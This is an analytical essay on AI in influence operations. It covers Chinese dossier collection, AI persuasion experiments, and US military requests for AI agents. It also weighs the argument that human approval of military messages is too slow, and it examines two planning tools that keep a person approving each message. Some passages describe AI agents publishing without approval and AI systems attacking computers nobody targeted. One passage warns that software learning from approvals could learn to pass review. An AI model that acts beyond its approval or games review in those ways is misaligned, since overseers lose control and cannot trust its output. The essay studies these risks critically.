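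The evidence for data collection is fairly solid. The papers list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress, according to The Record, and screenshots show recognisable names and faces. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records (reported in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*, 2026), or roughly one record for every person on the island.

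There is less evidence of actual campaigns. Vanderbilt University (2025) writes that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan, while the New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) treats the campaigns as fact, based on the company's internal documents. According to a Lawfare discussion with the two professors, the targets included Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. The discussion also covered how hard it is to measure the campaigns' effect. A company that wants government contracts has good reason to make its product sound automatic and successful, and the documents don't establish how much its staff still did by hand.

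It is also unclear who gave the orders. The documents indicate that GoLaxy worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but direct government control has not been publicly confirmed (Defense One, 2025). GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government agency (The Wire China, *GoLaxy in the News*, 2025).

### Simulated swarms

Schroeder and other researchers warned in a policy article in *Science* about "malicious AI swarms", large groups of AI personas that coordinate with one another. According to Rzeczpospolita's summary, *„Roje AI” wkraczają do polityki. Nowe zagrożenie dla demokracji*, one operator could run thousands of accounts that keep to a common story, adjust to the reaction and test millions of small variations to find what persuades. The researchers stress the danger of false consensus. A reader who would resist a single argument may give way when everyone in the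 discussion seems to agree. They think the 2028 US presidential election could be the real test. The article is a forecast, and the agent campaigns of 2026 match its description of how swarms would operate better than its description of their effects.

A later simulation, *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026), places such a swarm on an artificial social network. It ran campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and tracked each campaign from planning through posting and exposure to changes in the simulated population's beliefs. The beliefs did change, but they are variables that the researcher configured, so the changes reflect his assumptions about how people respond and can't confirm them. The simulation is more useful as a record of who did what, because it logs the actors, their objectives, the limits on their actions and who saw each message, which investigators of a real campaign seldom have in full.

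### Persuasion in a conversation

Experiments with real people give much firmer results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with skilled persuaders, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

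The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the unpolitical chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

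The researchers gave the human debaters a good chance by letting them pick the topics, paying them to prepare for about eight hours and offering prizes of up to £1,000. Many debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed their gap with the AI to 4.1 points.

The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over it, whereas the models had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups that number predicted persuasion very well. Whether the claims were true mattered much less, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims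 from inaccurate ones.

This suggests that the AI's full persuasive power would be hard to combine with careful human approval. An officer who checked 37 claims in a 15-minute conversation would have about 24 seconds for each, and would probably slow the exchange to the pace at which the advantage disappeared. But the experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show how much a delay alone would reduce the advantage.

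The effect extended to a small real decision in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the nonpolitical chat, a conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence. A conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these gains faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

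### From a conversation to a population

A covert campaign can't count on a 13-point shift, because few of its targets will give it fourteen minutes of attention. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to take part, received about £12 an hour, and read long messages because that was the task, with nobody arguing the other side. A false account on social media first has to compete for attention with posts from friends, rival accounts and football coverage, and the platform may delete it the next day.

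Suppose, for illustration, that the town in the forged-video example has 100,000 adults, and that the force's agent persuades 2,000 of them to talk for a quarter of an hour. If each person's opinion shifts by 13 points, the average opinion in the town shifts by 2,000 ÷ 100,000 × 13, or about a quarter of a point. If the effect fades as it did in the experiment, the average shift after ten months is less than 0.04 points. The shift would be larger if those 2,000 people persuaded their neighbours, or smaller if their neighbours talked them out of their new opinions.

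Hackenburg and colleagues themselves make a similar point, that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that commentators exaggerated AI's effect on the 2024 elections, partly because target audiences are hard to reach and votes depend on many other things. Although the review predates the agent campaigns of 2026, making accounts cheaper does not make voters pay attention to them.

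There is little direct evidence about the effects of real campaigns. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 papers and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information and found that only nine claimed to measure impact. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether they change public opinion. Her caution seems right. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare people who saw a campaign with similar people who did not, which is difficult because campaigners don't choose their audiences at random.

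These campaigns can still do harm. The arithmetic about averages applies to campaigns aimed at whole populations. A campaign aimed at one general and his staff needs to change only a few minds. The same was true of the false activist's conversations with his contacts, who already trusted the man they thought they were writing to. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper that proposes a replacement for the Breakout Scale, calls for measuring individual conversations between people and AI as well as the spread of content. Measuring conversations is the better way to assess campaigns aimed at a few people.

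### What militaries are buying

Public information about military purchases comes mostly from sellers and from requests to industry, including one from US special operations forces for AI agents that can do influence work. RAND found that units can also buy tools from their own operating budgets, which makes a full list of purchases hard to compile.

The American company Two Six Technologies sells a product called Sentr. According to *Winning the information war is as much about ideas and perception*, a Breaking Defense post that the company sponsored, Sentr finds hostile propaganda, helps users draft a reply, distributes the reply and tracks how well it works. It can also advise a commander that no reply is needed. The company claims that customers have cut their response time by 85 per cent, but it doesn't give the original response time or name any customers. Faster replies are also not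 necessarily more persuasive.

Two Six says that Sentr keeps a human in the loop. According to its post, this means people can check the software's reports about the information environment, which cite the original pages. This is a useful safeguard, although a model can cite a real page and still misread it. Two Six does not promise in the post that an officer must approve each message before release, which would be a separate safeguard. Sentr would also measure the success of messages it had helped write, so a commander would want a second source for that figure.

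The Army's plans for cyber operations, which target computers rather than opinions, go further. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported in October on documents that Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors. They describe a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, which calls for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and to identify and "neutralize" targets. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called the idea incredibly dangerous, because AI systems have already attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. The programme is at an early stage, and the documents describe what the Army wants to buy, which nobody may be able to deliver yet.

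## The argument that human approval is too slow

US Special Operations Command wants AI agents for influence campaigns and gives speed as a reason. The request is part of a list of equipment the command hopes to buy within five to seven years, made public in *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"* (Biddle, 2025). The command asked for agents, or groups of language models with specialised roles, to "increase the scale of influence operations". It wrote that the information environment moves too fast for its personnel to engage an online audience adequately, and that a purpose-built program would let it influence audiences "in real time".

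Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, replied that it develops and uses all its AI under the Pentagon's responsible AI framework, which he said requires "human oversight and decision-making". He did not specify which decisions people make, and whether his reply is compatible with the request depends on that. If an officer has to approve each post, the campaign can move only as fast as the officer, which the command called too slow. But an agent could post within seconds if an officer had only chosen the aim, audience and themes a month earlier, and Lessard's statement would still be true.

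The command has continued to look for AI agents. In December 2025 it invited companies to demonstrate them at a Florida range in April 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *SOCOM Invites Third Parties to Showcase Agentic AI Capabilities* (2025), though the invitation covered special operations in general.

The idea is older than today's language models. In *The Influence Machine*, Telley (2018), an Army information operations officer, imagined a system that writes its own content, picks the people most open to it and floods them with it. He mainly feared that a rival would build one, but he also wanted the US to publish more than its rivals, using truthful material. Software would sort footage from soldiers' cameras and turn military data into press releases. He argued that since Wall Street trusts AI with tens of billions of dollars in trades, perhaps the military "can let a computer manage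 a few social media accounts".

### The argument in five steps

The people who complain about slow approval rarely set out the whole argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People settle what they believe about an event within hours.
2. Approval of a military message takes days or weeks.
3. An earlier message would change the outcome.
4. The delay cannot be removed while people approve the messages.
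5. So the release decision should pass to machines.

The first three steps of the argument are reasons to act faster, but only the fourth is a reason to use machines. Several of the strongest critics of the present system reject that step.

### Do beliefs settle within hours?

Colonel John Wilcox and Major Ryan Walters open their Small Wars Journal article *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026) with a scene in which an operator has waited more than 72 hours for permission to publish a truthful exposé of foreign interference. Meanwhile, a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime has reached three million views and spread from Telegram to WhatsApp and the news, and riots start before the approval arrives.

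The scene is invented, so the 72 hours and the three million views are not data. The exposé also may not have countered the deepfake, since it covers foreign interference in general.

Wilcox and Walters write that narratives become "reality" in minutes, but they don't measure this. A shopkeeper who watches the video may doubt it at first, believe it for a few days and then change his mind. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that opinions can keep changing, since a single conversation shifted them and most of the shift later faded. But those were opinions about British policy, which may behave differently from a belief about whether a colonel ordered a killing.

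Telley's main historical example is about the volume of publishing over several years. He compares automated influence to the printing press in the Reformation, when Protestant printers greatly outproduced their Catholic opponents between 1521 and 1526, printing four times as many works in German in 1523. Martin Luther's side gained readers over about five years, and the example gives no reason to think that Catholic replies within an hour would have stopped it.

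The narrower claim that a denial must come before people act is easier to defend. The crowd at the gate will decide tonight whether to force its way in, and people can act on a rumour they only half believe. A denial published tomorrow afternoon will be too late to affect that decision, even if everyone then accepts it. But the host government may take weeks to reconsider whether it wants the troops there, and the town may argue for months about how the colonel's men treat detainees. The time available depends on what the audience is about to do, so a general rule of "within hours" is wrong.

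Elise Annett and James Giordano describe a different kind of speed gap in HSToday's *Autonomous Narrative Warfare*. In older campaigns, they say, people planned, published, assessed and revised in turn, whereas an AI agent can do all of this at once and keep adjusting to the audience's behaviour. They call this gap "human-machine narrative asymmetry". It plausibly describes how fast a campaign can produce messages, but the audience still reads them and talks to neighbours at human speed. Annett and Giordano recommend mostly defensive measures, such as protecting schools, media and elections, and more research. They don't recommend that American AI agents publish without approval.

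### How long approval takes

The evidence for the second step is better, although most of it comes from people who want the process changed. In Iraq, a simple leaflet or billboard typically took three to five days and some products took weeks, according to *The U.S. Counter-propaganda Failure in Iraq* (2007), an article in the *Middle East Quarterly*. An advertisement in a newspaper with a circulation below 50,000 needed the approval of numerous staffs, lawyers and officers as senior as a three-star general. Insurgents often circulated a polished video of an attack within hours.

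Riggs and Mayazadeh (2021) give longer times in an article on reforming PSYOP approval. A product may wait a few days or more at each stop, which in some cases adds up to two or three months and can come close to a year. Ordinary military statements also sometimes wait hours or days while several people sign off, according to a man who served with the Marines in Iraq and spoke to Task & Purpose.

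None of these figures is an average from records, and people remember their worst delays. Still, in accounts written years apart, approval often takes days and sometimes much longer, so the argument's second step is probably true of many products.

Sometimes, though, the slow approval is for the whole campaign rather than for individual messages. When the US was preparing for war with Iraq in 1990, its regional commander approved a plan for psychological operations, but other departments also had to agree. Operation Desert Shield began in August. The task force did not receive authority to act until December, as *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom* recounts. Tracy, in *Rising from the Ashes*, an Army history, calls the delay "near-crippling". The first messages went out almost immediately once Washington and Saudi Arabia had both agreed. An AI agent that could publish in a second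 would also have had to wait until December, because the two governments had not yet decided to run the campaign.

An approved programme, however, can last for years, and once it is in place, its approval no longer delays individual leaflets. US Africa Command was still working under a programme that the under secretary for policy had approved in September 2018, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025).

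Doctrine favours delegation, but Riggs and Mayazadeh describe products going up to the regional command for a final decision. If that is still common, some of the delay comes from senior commanders keeping authority they could have delegated.

### Would an earlier message have changed anything?

To test the third step, researchers would need to compare similar audiences that receive the same message at different times. Critics of slow approval instead cite cases, and other causes can explain the outcome in most of them.

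Riggs and Mayazadeh observe that two decades of psychological operations in Afghanistan produced very few large-scale changes in behaviour, and blame this partly on slow approval. However, RAND's *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective* (2012) reports that influence efforts became less successful between 2001 and 2010 as Afghans grew disenchanted with foreign occupation. Riggs and Mayazadeh describe the same approval system throughout the war, so slow approval cannot by itself explain that decline.

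Arturo Munoz, who wrote the RAND study, thought the most notable failure was in countering Taliban propaganda about civilian casualties. A faster reply would have helped if the Taliban had made up the deaths. If an air strike had killed a family, a quick denial would have been worse than a slow one, and a quick admission would not have removed the grievance.

The article on Iraq lists slow approval as one of nine shortcomings, along with abstract themes and a shortage of qualified staff. Messages about a better life had little effect on people with sewage in the street and six or seven hours of electricity a day. Iraqis ridiculed one expensive commercial that showed a suicide bombing with special effects in the style of *The Matrix*, and faster approval would not have prevented that.

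*The U.S. Counter-propaganda Failure in Iraq* also contains the best argument for speed. Coalition camera crews filmed important events and sent the pictures to headquarters almost live. Approval then took days, and by then the chance to use them had passed. The pictures were real and cheap, and some could have shown what insurgents had done to Iraqi civilians. More people would very probably have seen them if they had been released earlier, though nobody knows how many would have changed their minds.

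Telley cites British Army studies of Russian propaganda, which reported that replies took hours or days and by then were almost completely ineffective. He does not explain how the studies measured this. He does not conclude that faster replies are the answer, because he thinks liars can always outpace the people correcting them and that exposing a lie helps it spread. Instead, he wants a large flow of truthful material to reach the audience whether or not anyone has just lied to it. Much of that material can be reviewed before the force needs it.

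### Why approval takes so long

The fourth step in the argument is that the delay cannot be removed while people approve the messages. Riggs and Mayazadeh are impatient with the delay too, but they disagree. In the system they criticise, offices review a product one after another, and the State Department runs a second chain of review. They would send the product to every reviewer at once, with a common checklist and a deadline set by the commander. They expect approval within days, or hours if necessary, and they want only people to judge the products.

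A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose six reviewers read a leaflet one after another, and it sits in each reviewer's inbox for two days before they spend twenty minutes reading it. Approval takes twelve days, but the reviewers spend only two hours of that reading. If all six receive the leaflet at once, it is ready in about two days. If the commander also gives them a three-hour deadline, it is ready the same afternoon, and each reviewer still has twenty minutes to read it.

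Riggs and Mayazadeh want to run this process on a blockchain, a shared record that no single user can secretly alter. That might protect the record of who approved what, but the time savings come from the parallel review and the deadline, and an ordinary shared file could support both. A deadline also raises the question of whether an ambassador's silence counts as consent.

Chris Stangle, a retired officer who commanded a psychological operations group, similarly attributes most of the delay to "dead time". In Breaking Defense's *Speed, AI, and The Platform That Makes It Operational* (2026), he blames unclear ownership, one-at-a-time review, vague standards, fear of risk and incomplete paperwork. He claims that a better process could take two to eight hours with a person still approving every message. Stangle works for Peraton, a contractor developing such a system, and reports no trial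 of it, but his explanation of the delay doesn't depend on the product.

Wilcox and Walters also attribute delay to "phantom doctrine", their term for rules that staff officers impose and that appear in some old doctrinal pamphlet, but that no policy requires. This can be fixed at no cost. An officer who mistakes a recommendation for a legal limit may wait a week for permission she doesn't need.

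Staff shortages probably also slow approval. Earlier reports by the DoD Office of Inspector General found that key posts were vacant at the military's centre for online psychological operations and that the Army was not recruiting, training or keeping enough specialists. The inspectors did not measure approval times.

Software can also save time before the release decision. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke proposes agents that map which websites and accounts matter to an audience, check one another's work, and suggest when and where to send a message. People would validate the sources and keep several points of control. Yayboke is an executive at an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in this too. His main complaint is that the US focuses too much on the content of its messages and too little on their audience and timing. An agent could improve the choice of audience and timing without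 having the power to publish.

Some delay is useful, however. Mark Esper's order letting commanders bypass the State Department removed a slow stage of review, but it also removed the department's power to stop the campaign against China's vaccine. A table of approval times does not distinguish a reviewer who stops a harmful campaign from one who is absent.

The fourth step is therefore false for single messages such as a leaflet, a video or the first denial about the colonel, but it is more persuasive for conversations. Suppose residents post 3,000 questions under the denial overnight. If an officer needs one minute to check each drafted answer, the checking takes 50 hours, which is more than six officers can do in an eight-hour night. If each answer takes five minutes, the force needs more than thirty officers. People could still do it, but few headquarters have thirty spare officers who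 know the case and the language.

Even then, the force has alternatives to letting an agent answer everyone. It could publish one approved answer to the ten most common questions, or leave most comments alone. The claim that it must answer all 3,000 people individually would need evidence that this works better than a good public statement.

### From trained officers to software

Wilcox and Walters want to give people more freedom. They contrast a permission-based model, in which every action requires approval, with a parameters-based model, in which practitioners act freely within set limits. Under the second model, a commander might authorise a captain to rebut false accusations against allied troops, provided she uses confirmed facts and the force's own name. She could then publish at ten that the colonel had been in the capital all day, and tell her superiors afterwards.

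They also want the system to give more weight to the risk of doing nothing than to the risk of acting imperfectly. That is reasonable when an angry crowd is outside and a true statement is ready to publish, but it is a poor general rule. In the Philippines, doing nothing about the Chinese vaccine would have been far better than what the US military did.

The case for letting an AI agent publish within the same limits also depends on the agent keeping to them, and recognising situations the limits were not written for, at least as reliably as the trained officer would. When a resident asks whether the colonel's men were in her village last month, the captain can see that her confirmed facts don't cover the question and call someone. An agent might also pass the question on, or it might write a soothing answer that nobody has checked. The slowness of human approval is not evidence of which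 a particular system would do, so that system has to be tested.

Riggs and Mayazadeh reject this premise. They argue that no set of rules could cover everything that can go wrong with a message, so reviewers must be human. They wrote in 2021 and had in mind programs that answer yes or no to fixed questions. Current language models can apply a loosely worded instruction to a case it doesn't mention, so the objection is weaker than it was. It still has some force because the model in Anthropic's simulated campaigns needed substantial human direction.

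Supporters of automation could fairly reply that real officers are not ideal either. Wilcox and Walters themselves complain that influence practitioners have only general training and lack deep expertise in human behaviour. An agent might know the local language better than a tired captain. But the captain makes her mistake in one reply, and the next resident's question may make her think again, while an agent can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of conversations before anybody reads one. Superiors can also discipline the captain, which gives her a reason to be careful.

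On this evidence, slow approval is a good reason to review messages in parallel, fill vacant posts and give trained officers more authority. Slow approval supports letting software release messages only where a force must hold more conversations than its people can check and tests have shown that the software stays within its limits.

### Aiming at particular decisions

Major Joseph Augello, a PSYOP officer, doubts that the military's main problem is a lack of capability. In Small Wars Journal's *Targeting Decisions* (2026), he argues that planners should start from a decision that an adversary will make. They would work out when the adversary must make it, what criteria he will use and what information will reach him. They could then try to affect that information at one of three places: the sensor that collects it, the channel that carries it, or the staff who interpret it.

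Suppose an enemy general must decide by Thursday whether to send his reserve to a bridge. According to his army's manuals, he should withdraw once his supplies fall below a certain level, but Augello warns that a real commander may hold on longer out of determination or for political reasons. If planners learn that this general worries most about being cut off, signs of a threat to his supply road may influence him more than a thousand posts about his army's low morale.

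Augello's approach would greatly reduce the need for volume, because the audience is one general, his staff and perhaps the analysts who brief them. It could also reduce the pressure on approval. A message is useless if it reaches the general after Thursday, but the planners know that deadline in advance and can ask for approval on Monday. Augello says his method does not necessarily require new authorities or technologies, so it is an odd fit with a request for agents that increase the scale of influence operations.

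The method could also help with the forged video. The host government's ministers may soon decide whether the troops can stay, and a call to them from the ambassador, naming some of the forty witnesses, might help the colonel more than 3,000 replies to strangers. The method is harder to apply to the crowd at the gate because its members, unlike an organized adversary, have no staff or doctrine, and no set time for their decision.

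The method requires detailed knowledge of how particular people think, which may take planners months to collect and can still be wrong. Mistakes can also be more serious. Augello includes political leaders weighing escalation among the possible targets, and a false sign of an attack, meant to make such a leader hesitate, could instead persuade him to strike first. A force that sends only a few such messages has time for people to check every one, and a strong reason to do so.

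## Designs in which a person approves every message

Two recent designs use software to speed up the planning of influence operations and leave the final decision to a person. IMPACT, a tool from the Dutch research institute TNO, helps staff work out which kinds of action to propose to their commander. Chris Stangle of the contractor Peraton has proposed the Cognitive Target Nomination Packet, a standard file that would take an operation from the first alert to the commander's decision within eight hours. In both, software does much of the reading and sorting, and in Stangle's it also writes the first draft.

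### IMPACT, phase by phase

IMPACT, the Information Manoeuvre Planning and Coordination Tool, follows the three phases in which Dutch land forces plan at the tactical level, where a commander already has a task and must work out how to do it with the means available. "Information manoeuvre" is the Dutch military's term for using information to gain an advantage in an operation. *Making An Impact*, by Finlayson, Hoyle and colleagues, describes an unfinished version of the tool that TNO expected to complete by the end of 2025. The paper comes from a NATO symposium in Amsterdam in October 2024, as does Kosack and Krüger's *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare* (2025).

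In the understanding phase, intelligence staff describe the place and the audience. A classifier sorts incoming messages into categories such as political, military, economic and social. A chatbot searches long intelligence reports and helps planners pick out what matters for the mission. People decide which changes to watch for. Intelligence staff then draw the first version of an "effects map", a diagram of the mission's aims, the main actors and the conditions the force hopes to change.

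In the judgement phase, planners choose an effect from NATO's list, such as "manipulate" or "assure". The software then uses a decision tree, a fixed series of questions on matters such as preparation time and type of audience, to narrow a database of possible actions that the researchers compiled from published work on information operations. Each answer rules out some actions, and planners can mark an answer as fixed or flexible. Every remaining action has a percentage that shows how well it matches the planners' answers, not how likely it is to work. The planners fill in the details, with optional suggestions from the chatbot, and draw arrows on the map from each action to whatever they expect it to change. The software can then track chosen indicators, such as the tone of posts about the force.

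In the decision phase, the commander compares the options, weighs their risks and side effects, and picks one. Finlayson and colleagues want this last step to depend only on the commander's judgment.

The most important filter in this process is old technology. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, dates decision-support systems to the 1970s and notes that early ones relied heavily on decision trees. Decision trees are useful here because people can inspect them. If an option disappears, a planner can find the question that removed it and change the answer, which is seldom possible with a language model.

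The researchers designed this tree "using intuition", inspired by similar military planning tools, and took its criteria from published work and interviews with planning experts. They hope the tool will let planners compare options without human bias, but a tree built on intuition can't do that. At best, it applies the same bias for every user, which makes the bias easier to find.

### The planners in Lethovia

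TNO's demonstration is set in Lethovia, a fictional country that borders a hostile state called Robia. A Dutch battle group is there as part of an allied force. Its higher headquarters, the German-Netherlands Corps, has set the objective of manipulating the attitudes of Lethovia's pro-Robian population so that they support Robia's operations less and the allied force more. The battle group has four weeks to plan, prepare and carry out its activities.

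The intelligence staff first load the tool with material on Viktor Antonov, a populist politician who spreads disinformation to a loyal audience on Telegram, and Nicolai Zubrov, a centrist who mostly favours the allies and has close ties to the pro-Robian population. The planners then select "manipulate" and enter the time available. The software offers two options, meetings with local leaders and an online information campaign. The planners direct the campaign at Antonov's online activity, ask the software for five months of data on attitudes to the allies, and put their proposals on the map. One image of the dashboard also shows a denial-of-service attack, which floods an online service with traffic until it stops working. The commander would then have to choose. The demonstration ends before anyone writes a post.

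The planners in the demonstration appear to draw one arrow in the wrong color. On the effects map, a green arrow means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and a red arrow means that more of one leads to less of the other. The planners expect their campaign to have a negative influence on Antonov's online activity, yet they draw the arrow green, which means that the campaign will make him post more. That may well happen, since a populist can benefit from an attack by foreign soldiers, but it isn't what the planners meant. The software displays the effects that planners expect but doesn't calculate them, so a mistake like this could reach the commander.

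The indicators need similar care. If Antonov posts less on Telegram, the campaign may have worked, or he may have moved to another app. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which software analyzing Iranians' posts about an election had trouble interpreting text in context and still needed human supervision.

The demonstration also gives no role to a lawyer, an ambassador or the Lethovian government, although the audience lives in an allied country and Antonov leads a political movement there. A real headquarters would have to involve some of them. A denial-of-service attack and a talk with a politician look like the same kind of entry on the map, but they would normally need very different permissions.

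### What a demonstrator leaves open

Finlayson and colleagues interviewed experts while designing IMPACT, but they report no test in which planners used it. They built a "mock demonstrator", which shows that a planner can get from an objective to a short list of options without leaving the software, but doesn't show whether those options are good or whether staff choose better with the tool than without it.

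TNO could test this by giving two groups of planners the same scenario, but giving only one group IMPACT, and planting an error in the chatbot's summary to see who notices it. The scenario should also be messier than Lethovia, where the intelligence staff have prepared everything carefully, because a headquarters may have only what it can find online at ten at night, as in the forged-video case.

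Even with such a test, it would be hard to judge the paper's main claim, that IMPACT preserves meaningful human control. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* calls for robust ways to measure such control in its summary of the Amsterdam meeting (180 participants from 28 countries). TNO therefore had no agreed standard for judging its tool.

One of the researchers' reasons for limiting the AI to sorting and searching has also weakened. They thought AI reasoning was at an early stage and worried about invented answers. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, though they still make things up. The researchers' other reason is that decisions about influencing people require values and an understanding of human nature, and better software doesn't obviously weaken that argument.

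IMPACT ends when the commander chooses a plan. A force using it would still need another procedure for wording, approving and releasing messages.

### Stangle's nomination packet

Stangle's packet covers more of the process. He modelled it on lethal targeting, which the US military runs on a 72-hour cycle with a standard set of papers for each target. In Peraton's *Winning the Cognitive Domain* (2026), he argues that influence specialists have no equivalent, and that they lose clarity, speed and credibility with the boards that choose targets as a result. His packet would follow an operation through seven stages. Staff would link it to the commander's intent (the stated purpose and desired result), describe the audience, analyse it, test the arguments, obtain a decision, deliver the messages and assess the result. Influence specialists would lead the work, intelligence staff would check it,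 lawyers would review it and the commander would decide.

In May 2026 Stangle added a timetable, published by Breaking Defense. The clock starts with the event that the force may want to answer.

| Hours | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | Monitors the information environment, detects something unusual and issues an alert with some context | No task named |
| ½ to 2 | Fills in the packet, including the audience profile, the proposed effect, draft arguments and legal warnings | The packet's author refines the draft |
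| 2 to 4 | Sends the packet to all reviewers at once, with sources already rated and risks already scored | Legal, intelligence and other reviewers check and approve it |
| 4 to 5 | Produces the final dissemination plan, with channels, messengers and timing | No task named |
| 5 to 8 | Presents three options and their implications | The commander chooses |

Stangle's rule is that "no AI-generated message reaches a target audience without human approval". He adds that "because the model said so" never justifies a decision, and he leaves cultural nuance, ethical reasoning and accountability to people. The system would record each approval with a digital signature that nobody can alter. The signature can't show how carefully the person read the material before approving it.

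In the case of the forged video, an alert would come by 10:30 p.m. and a draft by midnight. The reviewers would finish at 2:00 a.m., and the commander would decide between 3:00 and 6:00 a.m. That is much faster than several days and may be soon enough for the host government's ministers, but it is too late for the crowd at the gate. Stangle also says the whole process could take as little as two hours, but in his timetable the commander doesn't receive the packet until the fifth hour.

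The order of the steps also creates a problem, because the software produces the dissemination plan after the reviewers have approved the packet, before anyone knows who will deliver the message. For example, the lawyer might clear a denial assuming that the force will sign it, and the software might then propose that a friendly local newspaper carry it without mentioning the force. The commander will see the change, but the lawyer may not. Stangle could easily fix this by sending the plan back to the reviewers.

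He would also need to add a step for the final wording. The timetable includes draft arguments but does not specify when the messages are finished or who reads them, though his rule clearly requires someone to read them. In the video case, that person must have time to check the wording and know the local language well enough to catch the ambiguous word for "detainee".

Stangle says that his process keeps every human decision point, but it would replace one kind of human scrutiny with a simulation. That scrutiny is the "murder board", a panel of colleagues who attack a plan before the commander sees it. A simulation can run through more possible outcomes than a panel, but it relies on somebody's assumptions about how the audience will react. A sceptical major on the panel can challenge those assumptions and ask whether the colonel's soldiers have treated all their detainees well, which no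 simulation of the audience would reveal.

### The workload claim and the company's interest

Stangle writes that a team can now manage three to five packets at once, and that with the new platform each member could manage ten to twenty operations. Because the second figure is per person, the claim implies that a team of five could manage 50 to 100 operations, at least ten times as many as now.

Peraton's software might well save the team that much drafting. But the lawyers and the commander would receive at least ten times as many packets, and Stangle doesn't say how they would find time to review them. The delay could move from drafting to review. One officer probably couldn't understand ten or twenty audiences well enough to correct the software's account of them, since good fieldwork on a single audience can take six months.

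He cites no trial to support the timetable or the workload figures. He introduces the timetable with "In my mind", so it is best read as a proposal.

He also has a commercial interest in it. The Cipher Brief lists him as a Director for Cognitive Warfare at Peraton. Two days before his May article, Peraton (2026) announced the commercial release of IRIS, the data platform on which the packet would run. Breaking Defense also ran the April article about the packet, under the title *Winning the cognitive domain* and labeled "Sponsored Post". FedScoop reported that Peraton had won a Pentagon order worth up to $979 million over five years to help US Central Command plan, carry out and assess work against adversaries' misinformation. Because Peraton helps run such campaigns, it could gain from quicker approval even if nobody bought its approval software.

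Peraton says that American combatant commands have used IRIS since April 2025. This is some evidence that the platform works, but not that the packet does. The core tools listed on the product page answer questions, analyse data, map events and monitor the media. The announcement also mentions a module for planning psychological operations. On these two pages, Peraton does not claim that IRIS already fills in packets or sends them round for approval, and it gives no approval times.

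A fair trial would need to measure speed and also include some packets with serious faults, to count how many the reviewers catch. If approval takes a quarter of the time and reviewers reject fewer packets, the packets may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Stangle expects the hundredth packet to be faster than the first because the platform will have learned from the previous ninety-nine. If it learns mainly from what reviewers approved, it could become good at writing packets that pass review, whether or not the operations are wise.

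### What the software settles before a person looks

Stangle insists that AI makes no decisions in his design. That is true if a decision means the commander's final choice, but Annett and Giordano's objection to relying on final approval applies here too. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), from TNO and the Australian defence research organisation, agree with them in their Amsterdam symposium paper on defending social media against hostile campaigns. They write that a human's final say "does not guarantee appropriate human control", because a machine may examine some actors more closely than others and people accept its advice too easily.

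The first decision is which events reach the staff. With IMPACT, people choose the triggers and indicators, so the software flags what they thought of in advance. If they chose the tone of posts about the force as an indicator, they would notice the forged video once enough people were angry, which might be late. Stangle's AI would detect anything unusual and compare it with the commander's aims, so it might find the video sooner. But it might also miss a resident's post, shared by eleven people, about men missing from her village. Reviewers can't act on events they are never shown, so a headquarters could reduce this risk by having someone read a random sample of what the software didn't flag.

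The software also narrows the options. An IMPACT planner who dislikes the two suggestions can loosen the filters to look for others, but only actions in the database can appear. The commander in Stangle's design receives three options and may not know what the software rejected. Neither description makes clear whether the choices include doing nothing, which should be an option for the forged video.

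The two designs differ most in how they treat risk. IMPACT produces no risk score, so the planners and the commander must judge the dangers from the map and the intelligence. In Stangle's design, the AI scores eight kinds of risk before the reviewers start. Peraton's *Risk as Design Input* (2026) lists them as risks to the mission, the force's own people, its partners, wider strategy, and reputation, along with harm to the audience, the risk of doing nothing, and the risk that success causes an escalation.

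This list has several strengths. Many planners would forget the last item, and seven of the eight concern the dangers of acting. Stangle also keeps the scores separate, because a single total could hide a serious danger behind several small ones.

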